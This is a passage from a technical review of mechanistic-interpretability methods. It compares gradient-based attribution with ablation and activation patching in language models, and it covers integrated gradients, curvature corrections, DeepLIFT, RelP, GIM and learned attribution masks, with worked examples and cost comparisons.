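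On the sorting task, the gradient ranked some components far higher than ablation did, most of them heads in the second layer. Ablating one of these overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, and two of the ten models then sorted no lists correctly.

In Ye's experiments, the drop from joint ablation is 14 times the average drop from ablating a single head. Ye describes this as 14 times what the single ablations predict, but independent effects would add up, so the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the single drops. Ye counts 35 overrated heads across the ten sorting models, an average of 3.5 per model. If each joint ablation covered all the overrated heads in its model, the single drops would sum to about 11 points. The actual drop is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

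Ye concludes that the gradient failed because it can't distinguish redundant components from indispensable ones. But on sorting, the redundancy is a problem for single ablation at least as much as for the gradient. The gradient ranked these components as important, and together they were, but ablating them one at a time made them look dispensable. Another of Ye's tests on sorting supports this reading. Removing the two most overrated components lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated.

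The evidence against the gradient is stronger on reversal, even though the overall correlation there was higher. Removing the two components that the gradient most underestimated caused a drop of 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the two it most overestimated.

Neither result transfers directly to attribution maps, because Ye's score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, not gradient × activation. This gradient tended to be larger in early layers, so the redundant heads may have scored high partly because of their position. The comparison also involves two different quantities, the gradient of the loss and the change in the share of lists that were exactly right.

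Checking for every kind of redundancy is rarely feasible. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete causal account of n components would require intervening on every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. That is about a million passes for Ye's 20 components, and far too many to run for a layer of neurons.

The choice of intervention can make redundancy easier to detect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares setting heads' outputs to zero with replacing them by averages from contrasting prompts (patching). It notes that patching can change the response even when other components preserve it after ablation. This can happen, for example, when the remaining heads carry enough of the signal to make up for silenced heads, but not enough to outweigh heads that push the other way. A gradient score that disagrees with zero ablation may therefore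 agree with patching.

### Plateaus in the response

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolates between the residual-stream vectors of two prompts after the first layer and measures how the model's output changes. The output hardly changes over long stretches, then changes sharply. The paper calls these stretches stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the borders between regions become sharper with training and model size.

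When an activation is on a plateau, where small changes to it barely affect the output, the gradient there underestimates the effect of a patch that moves the activation across the plateau's border. The same happens with a saturated attention weight. A gradient taken at the border can overestimate the effect.

Stable regions are much larger than the regions in which every gate keeps its state. Moving between two prompts typically crossed one stable-region border, while hundreds or thousands of gates switched. This fits the earlier point that errors from individual gates partly cancel. The number of switched gates is therefore a poor predictor of when the output will change abruptly.

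Plateaus also occur in internal activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), researchers rotated residual-stream vectors at layer 2, keeping their length constant, and measured the response in the residual stream's second-to-last layer. They chose layers this far apart because plateaus are more pronounced over greater distances. An internal target many layers after its source can therefore have the same problem as an output score.

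The usual explanation is that later layers correct small disturbances. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a cluster of regions toward which the layers pull nearby activations. These regions distinguish a model's own activations from artificial ones with similar statistics. When the researchers steered a model toward another language, adjusting the strength to move the activations into a different region produced more tokens in that language than a fixed strength did. A gradient can suggest which direction to move the activations, but because it measures only the local slope, it doesn't show how far they must move.

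*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse feature harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling its activation did. In a linear model, the two changes would move every later activation by equal amounts in opposite directions. Weakening the feature affected the output almost as much as removing it, so much of the change happened before the feature reached zero.

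### Which conditions predict agreement

The size of the change most clearly affects how well gradients agree with interventions. The stable-region experiments moved the entire residual-stream vector, whereas Zhang and colleagues patched one neuron at a time, which is more likely to keep the stream within the same stable region. This probably explains much of why gradients can find important neurons even though a model's overall response is far from linear.

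*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, compares gradient predictions with the measured effects of patching neurons. The prompt was about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the patched activations came from the same prompt about San Francisco. In one test, the gradient predicted that the gap between "Sacramento" and "Austin" would shift by 7.70, but it shifted by 5.71. In further tests, the predictions were close when few neurons were patched but too high when many were. Increasing the strength of the patch beyond full replacement brought no further gain.

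The evidence on depth is less direct. Plateaus grow with distance, which suggests that gradients become less reliable as more layers intervene, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of the error to the network after the patched component. But Wulff and Cangelosi describe the errors in π0.5 inconsistently, as largest in early layers in one passage and as growing toward later layers in another. The kind of layer probably matters as well as the number. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing every LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching on the residual stream more accurate, so most of the error there must have come from elsewhere.

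Redundancy is harder to use as a predictor of agreement, because gradients and single ablations can agree even when both miss a shared effect, as they do for the OR gate.

Gradients are much more reliable for choosing which sources to test than for estimating how much each contributes. For an internal target, they are therefore most likely to work when used to shortlist single neurons, heads or features a few layers before the target. If the size of an effect matters, researchers can patch a shortlisted source at several strengths, which takes only a few forward passes and shows whether the response is linear, levels off or jumps.

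## Corrections: path integrals, curvature and changed backward rules

A gradient map poorly predicts the effect of an intervention when the gradient changes between the current activation and its replacement. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the gradient over several points, estimating how quickly it changes, or replacing the derivatives in the backward pass with other multipliers. Newer methods run some interventions and use the results to correct the attribution scores, or learn the scores entirely from interventions.

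### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which the background section applied to the squaring network, averages the gradient along a straight line. Let x be the current values of the sources, x′ the baseline and t the target. The line consists of the points

x(α) = x′ + α (x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the target changes along this line at the rate

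dt/dα = the sum of (x_i − x_i′) · ∂t/∂x_i over all sources

Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives t(x) − t(x′). Each source's score is its own part of that total:

score of source i = (x_i − x_i′) · the average of ∂t/∂x_i along the line

The scores therefore sum to t(x) − t(x′), which is the completeness property. The derivation does not require the sources to be inputs or the target to be an output. For an internal map, one inserts x(α) at the earlier layer, runs the network up to the target, and takes the target's gradient with respect to x(α).

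Averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline corrects the earlier example in which the gradient had the wrong sign. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope −1 above 1. From the baseline 0 to x = 1.5, the average slope is (1·1 − 1·0.5) / 1.5 = 1/3, so the score is 1.5 · 1/3 = +0.5, which is correct, whereas gradient × activation gave −1.5.

Software has to approximate the average with a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, seven fall below the second neuron's threshold and three above it, which gives a score of 0.6. Smooth functions need fewer points. For the attention weight that falls from 0.98 to 0.016, four points give a drop of 0.967, compared with a true drop of 0.964 and a gradient estimate of 0.157.

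### One source at a time, or all of them together

If only one source changes along the path, completeness makes its score equal to its exact patching effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a limited number of points. This holds even if the activations along the path are unrealistic, because the total depends only on the two endpoints.

But there is then little reason to compute the integral, because patching the source takes one forward pass, while the integral takes a forward and a backward pass for every point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* calculates that ten points for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head exactly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

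Path integrals take less computation when all the sources in a layer move together, because ten points then give every score. The scores divide up the joint effect, so they need not match the effects of single ablations. In the squaring network, the scores are 10 and 1, but removing the sources one at a time changes the target by −8 and +1. For the OR gate at (1, 1), each source gets ½, although removing either one alone has no effect. The joint path is therefore a useful check for redundancy that both gradients and single ablations miss.

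The division of credit between a₁ and a₂ depends on the baseline. If the baseline for a₂ in the squaring network is its current value of 1 instead of 0, a₂ gets 0 and a₁ gets 8. Zero is a sensible baseline for a sparse feature because the feature is usually inactive. For a whole residual-stream vector, the vector from a matched prompt is easier to defend than zero, because the model never produces a vector of zeros.

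The division of credit also depends on the middle of the path, where the inserted vectors may be unlike anything the model produces. If the target is flat near both ends of the path, nearly all the credit comes from the gradients in between, where the target changes. Those gradients may give one source more credit for reasons unrelated to either prompt. The scores still add up correctly, so checking the sum won't reveal the problem.

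### Conductance

Conductance is a version of integrated gradients for hidden units that moves the model's input instead of the hidden layer. As the input goes from its baseline to its current value, each hidden unit h traces its own path. Its score is

conductance of h = the integral of (∂t/∂h) · (dh/dα) from α = 0 to α = 1

Conductance weights each small change in h by the target's slope with respect to h at that point on the path. If the target depends on the input only through the layer that contains h, the conductances of all units in that layer add up to the total change in the target.

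Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the target is h₁h₂. Conductance gives 1/3 to h₁ and 2/3 to h₂. Integrated gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the hidden layer gives 1/2 to each. That line passes through (1/2, 1/2), which no input produces, because x = 1/2 makes h₂ equal to 1/4.

Conductance avoids these impossible combinations, but in a language model its inputs lie between token embeddings and usually don't correspond to any token. Interpolating along a straight line in the hidden layer is closer to patching, because it changes the same activations that a patch would overwrite.

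### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues used integrated gradients, a path-integral method, to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature, and each connection between features, affects the model's output. Features whose scores exceed a threshold form the circuit, which can also include the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repeated this analysis on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit, they mean-ablated everything outside it and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remained:

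faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for half. But removing the reconstruction errors of the residual-stream autoencoders severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable features were not enough by themselves, however accurate their scores were.

### One gradient, halfway along

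If only one gradient can be computed, the midpoint of the path is a better place to compute it than either end. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that for a patch of a whole state, the gradient halfway between the old and new states, multiplied by the change, has only third-order error. Halving a small change therefore makes the error about eight times smaller, compared with four times for the ordinary gradient. The two ends are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so curvature shifts the target by the same amount at both and cancels in the difference.

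In the squaring network, the slope with respect to a₁ is 6a₁ − 2a₂. When a₁ changes from 2 to 0, the slope at the midpoint is 4, which gives the exact change of −8. Using the slope at the starting point instead predicts a change of −20.

The midpoint gradient eliminates the second-order error only if the score includes the entire change. If one computes the gradient halfway along a change to the whole vector and then uses it to predict the effect of patching only one direction, the second-order error returns. The total of a midpoint attribution map can therefore be more reliable than its separate entries.

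Tanyel and Ayvaz also combine the slope at the midpoint with the slopes at the two ends, for patches of the last state before the output and test sets in which every pair of inputs also appears in reverse. The average of the end slopes has an error about twice as large as the midpoint's and opposite in sign, so the errors cancel when that average gets a weight of one third and the midpoint two thirds. The difference between the two estimates also gives the rough size of the third-order error.

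None of this helps much when the slope changes abruptly. For the attention weight that drops from 0.98 to 0.016, the midpoint lies on the steepest part of the curve, so the predicted drop is 1.99, which is more than the weight can fall. For the ReLU example with the wrong sign, the midpoint is x = 0.75, where the second neuron is off, so the score is +1.5 instead of +0.5.

### Adding the curvature

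*When Attribution Patching Lies* stays at the starting point and estimates how the slope changes from there. If a patch changes a source x by δ, then

t(x + δ) − t(x) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

The first term is the usual gradient estimate, and ½ δᵀHδ is its leading correction. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the target's second derivatives with respect to the source. The paper's target is the log probability of the correct next token, but the formula is the same for an internal target.

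A source with thousands of entries has a Hessian with millions, but the correction only needs the vector Hδ, the Hessian-vector product. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run a backward pass to get g, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Multiply g by δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to x in a second backward pass. The result is Hδ, and multiplying it by ½δ gives the correction.

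On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the gradient alone.

For a₁ in the squaring network, the second derivative is 6 and δ is −2. The correction is ½ · 6 · 4 = 12, which turns the estimate of −20 into the exact answer of −8.

The second derivative has to account for the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

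The size of the correction relative to the gradient estimate also serves as a warning. The paper's reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

A score well below 1 suggests that the gradient estimate is reliable, and a score near 1 means that the curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. For the saturated attention weight, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.157. The correction adds 0.602, giving an estimated drop of 0.76, much closer to the true drop of 0.96. The reliability score is 3.8, which correctly indicates that the original estimate is unreliable.

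### Why a ReLU defeats a single step

A ReLU's second derivative is zero away from its kink, so the correction in the wrong-sign example at x = 1.5 is zero and the score remains −1.5. The reliability score is also zero, which indicates a fully reliable estimate, although the estimate has the wrong sign.

A multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts, computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each, and adds up the results. On smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/K². On a ReLU, the corrections stay zero, but the new gradients reflect any neuron that has switched off. Moving from x = 1.5 to 0 in a single step predicts a change of +1.5, and five steps predict −0.3. The true change is −0.5.

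The paper tests only models with smooth activation functions, so its results don't show how the correction performs with ReLU neurons. Sparse autoencoder thresholds between the source and the target cause the same difficulty.

### How well the curvature correction works

The main test compares the estimated effects of attention heads with their true effects, measured by exact patching. The error in this table is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects on the task.

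| Model and task | Gradient | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

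A single step more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M with indirect objects. The activations change so much between the two prompts that the curvature at the start is a poor approximation for the rest of the path.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* claims that one step lowers the error for the top five heads by 72–90%, but its table shows a reduction of about a third on GPT-2. The 72–90% range comes from an appendix and is the median reduction over all heads on a more general set of prompts. The gradient's median error on those prompts was already only 4–7% before the correction. So the correction works very well for a typical head but much less consistently for the heads that researchers most want to measure.

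Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows, but in the rows on factual tasks, ten points left an error of 64% on Pythia-410M. On the indirect-object task, the same model's error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. If curvature along the path caused most of the remaining error, more points should have reduced it. Some of the error probably has another cause, such as a mismatch between what the scores and the patching runs measured.

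For example, head L4H11 in GPT-2 detects repeated tokens and matters for identifying indirect objects. Exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Adding the curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head was also flagged by its reliability score of 1.32, so a researcher who measured only the flagged heads would have found it.

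The reliability score is less precise as a general warning of inaccurate gradient estimates. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The paper reports much better separation of accurate and inaccurate estimates after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects. That is encouraging, because errors in estimating small effects matter least to a researcher.

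For sparse features, the plain gradient estimate leaves little error to correct. The paper estimated the effects of about 2,500 autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. The plain gradient estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching, and the curvature term still reduced the average error by more than 80%. Patching one feature usually changes the stream only slightly, and gradient estimates are most accurate for small changes.

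### One curvature calculation for every source

A separate Hessian-vector product for each source takes more computation than patching each source exactly. The correction therefore saves time only if one calculation covers all sources, which is how an appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes it. But if all the changes enter the same product, the result for each source also includes its interactions with the others. The squaring network shows the difference:

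| | a₁ set to 0 | a₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | −20 | −2 |
| Corrected with a separate product for each source | −8 | +1 |
| Corrected with one product for both sources | −10 | −1 |
| True effect of the single ablation | −8 | +1 |

The shared product gives exactly the integrated-gradients scores with their signs reversed. It divides the joint effect of −11 correctly but gives the wrong effect for each single ablation.

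The same thing happens in a gated neuron that multiplies two factors, 3 and 2. The gradient correctly predicts that removing either factor lowers the product by 6. A shared correction changes each prediction to 3, as the half rule does. Whether to use a batched curvature correction therefore depends on whether the map should predict single ablations or divide up a total.

In its tests on a circuit benchmark, the paper computed the correction separately for each connection. The five-step version did better than the plain gradient and all-at-once integrated gradients on both of the benchmark's measures in five of six settings. This supports the accuracy of the separately computed correction, but not of the shared one, which takes less compute.

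### DeepLIFT: ratios instead of slopes

The remaining corrections that need only one backward pass change the multipliers it uses. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, first runs the network on a reference input. At each nonlinearity y = f(z), it then replaces the slope f′(z) with

(y − y₀) / (z − z₀)

where y₀ and z₀ are the values on the reference run. The chain rule combines these ratios in the same way as ordinary derivatives. This is known as the rescale rule.

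With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT computes a ratio for each of the two neurons in the wrong-sign example. The first neuron's input and output both rise by 1.5, so its ratio is 1. The second neuron's input goes from −1 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so its ratio is 1/3. The combined multiplier is 1 − 2 × 1/3 = 1/3, and the score is 1/3 × 1.5 = +0.5, which is correct. Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints.

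The rescale rule can still miss a cause when two sources push a neuron in opposite directions. In the minimum function x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the neuron is off at both the reference (0, 0) and the current input (1, 3). Its ratio of output change to input change is therefore zero, so x₂ gets no credit.

DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative inputs separately. It averages the positive input's effect on the neuron when it is added first and when it is added after the negative input, and it treats the negative input the same way. Here x₁ raises the neuron by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, so its average effect is 0.5. The same calculation shows that x₂ lowers the neuron by 0.5. Since the function subtracts the neuron's output from x₁, each source gets 0.5. This agrees with the Shapley-Shubik division described in the section on ReLU gates.

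The ratio is defined for functions with one input. Each softmax weight depends on every score, and each normalised entry depends on the whole vector, so transformers need additional rules for softmax and normalisation.

### RelP: relevance propagation as a patching estimate

Layer-wise relevance propagation has rules for each part of a transformer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use them in place of the gradient in attribution patching. The score is still the difference between the activations on two prompts multiplied by a vector from one backward pass. Only that vector changes:

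- At a GELU or SiLU, the pre-activation z is multiplied by a smooth gate, such as Φ(z). RelP keeps the gate constant.
- In attention, it keeps the attention weights constant.
- In a normalisation step, it keeps the denominator constant.
- Where two computed values are multiplied, it halves the gradient to each.

The last three rules appeared in earlier sections as separate choices, and frozen replacement models also use two of them. The first rule is new. At z = 1, the slope of GELU is 1.083, but RelP uses Φ(1) = 0.841. RelP's multiplier times z equals the neuron's actual output, so this is DeepLIFT's rescale rule with a reference of z = 0. It also corrects the ordinary gradient's sign error at z = −1.

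RelP doesn't help when a patch switches a neuron on or off. If a patch moves a GELU neuron's input from z = −3 to z = 2, RelP uses the gate value at −3 and predicts that the activation will rise by 0.007, but it actually rises by 1.96. For a ReLU, RelP's rule is identical to the ordinary gradient.

Despite this, RelP agreed much better with activation patching than the ordinary gradient did. The comparison covered 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models with up to seven billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. RelP also improved the estimates for the residual stream considerably, and those for attention outputs less.

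It isn't clear which rule caused the improvement. Freezing the denominator suits patches that replace a whole vector with one of similar length, as these experiments did. But in earlier experiments, removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't improve attribution patching on the residual stream, which suggests that normalisation isn't the whole explanation. A correlation also wouldn't show whether all the scores were too large or too small by the same factor.

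RelP matched the faithfulness of integrated gradients with ten points on the sparse feature circuits described above, and did slightly better on circuits of neurons. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, so choosing a circuit with it takes less compute.

RelP's rules also work with an internal target. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used them to trace MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. A token's score is its embedding times the modified gradient of the neuron's activation. The paper traced 128 random neurons in each layer, each on the text that activated it most. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on distant text. A researcher who looks only at the words around a neuron's strongest activations would miss that distant text.

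This measurement describes how the scores are distributed, not whether they match the effects of interventions. Because the rules freeze attention, the scores omit a token's effect on where a head attends. The real dependence on distant tokens may therefore be larger or smaller than the map shows.

### GIM: a correction that helps circuits and hurts single heads

GIM (Edin et al.) addresses attention self-repair, in which attention shifts to another token with the same content. In the backward pass, it computes the softmax derivative at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. It also treats normalisation denominators as constants and reduces the gradient where attention multiplies two computed values. It leaves the slopes of activation functions unchanged, so it doesn't correct for gates switching on or off.

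Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.4995 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight of 0.001 and a value of 0. Doubling the temperature changes the weights to about 0.489, 0.489 and 0.022, and makes the derivative of the output with respect to the first token's score more than ten times as large. This larger derivative worsens the gradient estimate for a patch that lowers only the first score by 12, since the output falls by just 0.001. It improves the estimate if the patch lowers both of the first two scores by 12, because the output then falls by 0.99.

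This explains how GIM can do well on circuit benchmarks and poorly on individual heads. A circuit benchmark removes many components at once, so a method scores higher if it finds redundant ones. The same method scores lower when compared with single patches, because it gives credit to components that others could replace.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* made the second kind of comparison and found that GIM had significantly larger errors than the ordinary gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the error for the top five heads was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with the ordinary gradient. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for the ordinary gradient.

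However, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6% in another comparison in the same paper, which covered 20 prompts and all heads of Pythia-410M. GIM may therefore help with typical heads and overcorrect the most important ones, although the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Changed backward rules apply the same correction to every model and prompt. Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates the correction from the model. It computes gradient scores for a whole layer, patches a few components exactly, and uses the errors in their gradient scores to predict the errors for the rest. In their main experiments on MLP neurons, they patched 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which is 1.8% of the layer in Gemma-2-9B.

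The method depends on the errors following a pattern. If the gradient is too low by about 0.1 for most of the measured neurons, adding 0.1 to the gradients of the unmeasured ones will usually help. In the previous section's Gemma-2-9B test, such a shift did better than spending the same time measuring more neurons.

One version of the method avoids exact measurements by using random probes to estimate each source's own second derivative. This can work because, when the changes in the sources enter the Hessian product with random signs, their interactions cancel on average. This separates the individual effects that the shared Hessian product mixes together. But the probes measure curvature only at the current activation, while exact measurements also capture the effect of a gate switching or an attention weight leaving saturation.

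Guided-AP learns from single patches, so it cannot reveal redundancy that single patches miss. Its corrections can also fail on new prompts, as they did for one of the Qwen models in the previous section.

### Learning the ranking directly

*Matryoshka attribution* treats attribution as a training problem. It gives each component a score s and improves the scores over many steps:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components that should keep their own activations.
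2. Turn each score into a mask α = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is the constant that makes all the masks add up to k.
3. Replace each component's activation with α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value from another prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still performs the task, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Changing the budget at every step produces a single ranking that works for circuits of many sizes. Because the model runs with many components altered at once, the method can capture gate switches and interactions that a single gradient misses.

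Training mask scores by gradient descent is closely related to the gradient methods. The first gradient with respect to the scores is the gradient with respect to the activation times the difference between the two activations, computed in the partly masked model. In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives scores equivalent to integrated gradients with some parts of the path weighted more than others. Further training can improve on these scores.

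The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits in four models, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next method. The score is roughly the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the correct answer. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components produce a much stronger preference for the correct answer than the full model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that reduce this preference. *Matryoshka attribution* itself criticises the measure for allowing such values and for giving large circuits too much weight, and it reports strong results on an alternative that counts correct choices.

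This is a serious limitation for an attribution map, because components that suppress the target help explain its value, but a loss that rewards a higher target puts them at the bottom of the ranking. For an internal target, a loss that penalises any change from its original value would be more suitable. The learned scores would still only rank the components. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that a component contributed 3 units.

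### Costs and repairs

The table compares the methods for n sources on one pair of prompts. "Redundancy" means that either of two sources is enough.

| Method | Computation | Gate switches | Saturated attention | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients, all sources in a layer together | A forward and a backward pass per point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
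| Curvature, one step, shared | About 3 times the gradient | Not for ReLU | Partly | Not for ReLU |
| DeepLIFT | Like the gradient | Yes | Needs extra rules | Often |
| RelP | Like the gradient | No | No, it freezes attention | No |
| GIM | Like the gradient | No | Partly | In attention |
| Guided-AP | Gradient plus a few hundred patches per layer | On average | On average | No |
| Matryoshka attribution | Up to thousands of training steps | Yes | Yes | Partly |
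| Exact patching of each source | n forward passes | Yes | Yes | No |

A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so integrating over ten points, with one forward and one backward pass at each, takes about as much computation as 30 exact patches. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for a few dozen sources, unless the aim is to divide a joint effect among them.

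Both take less compute when the target is internal, because the network only has to run from the source's layer to the target's. If the two are three layers apart in a 40-layer model, a patch takes less than a tenth of the compute of a full forward pass. A researcher can therefore measure many more sources exactly than in the experiments on model outputs, so the approximate corrections are most useful for whole layers of neurons or very large feature dictionaries.
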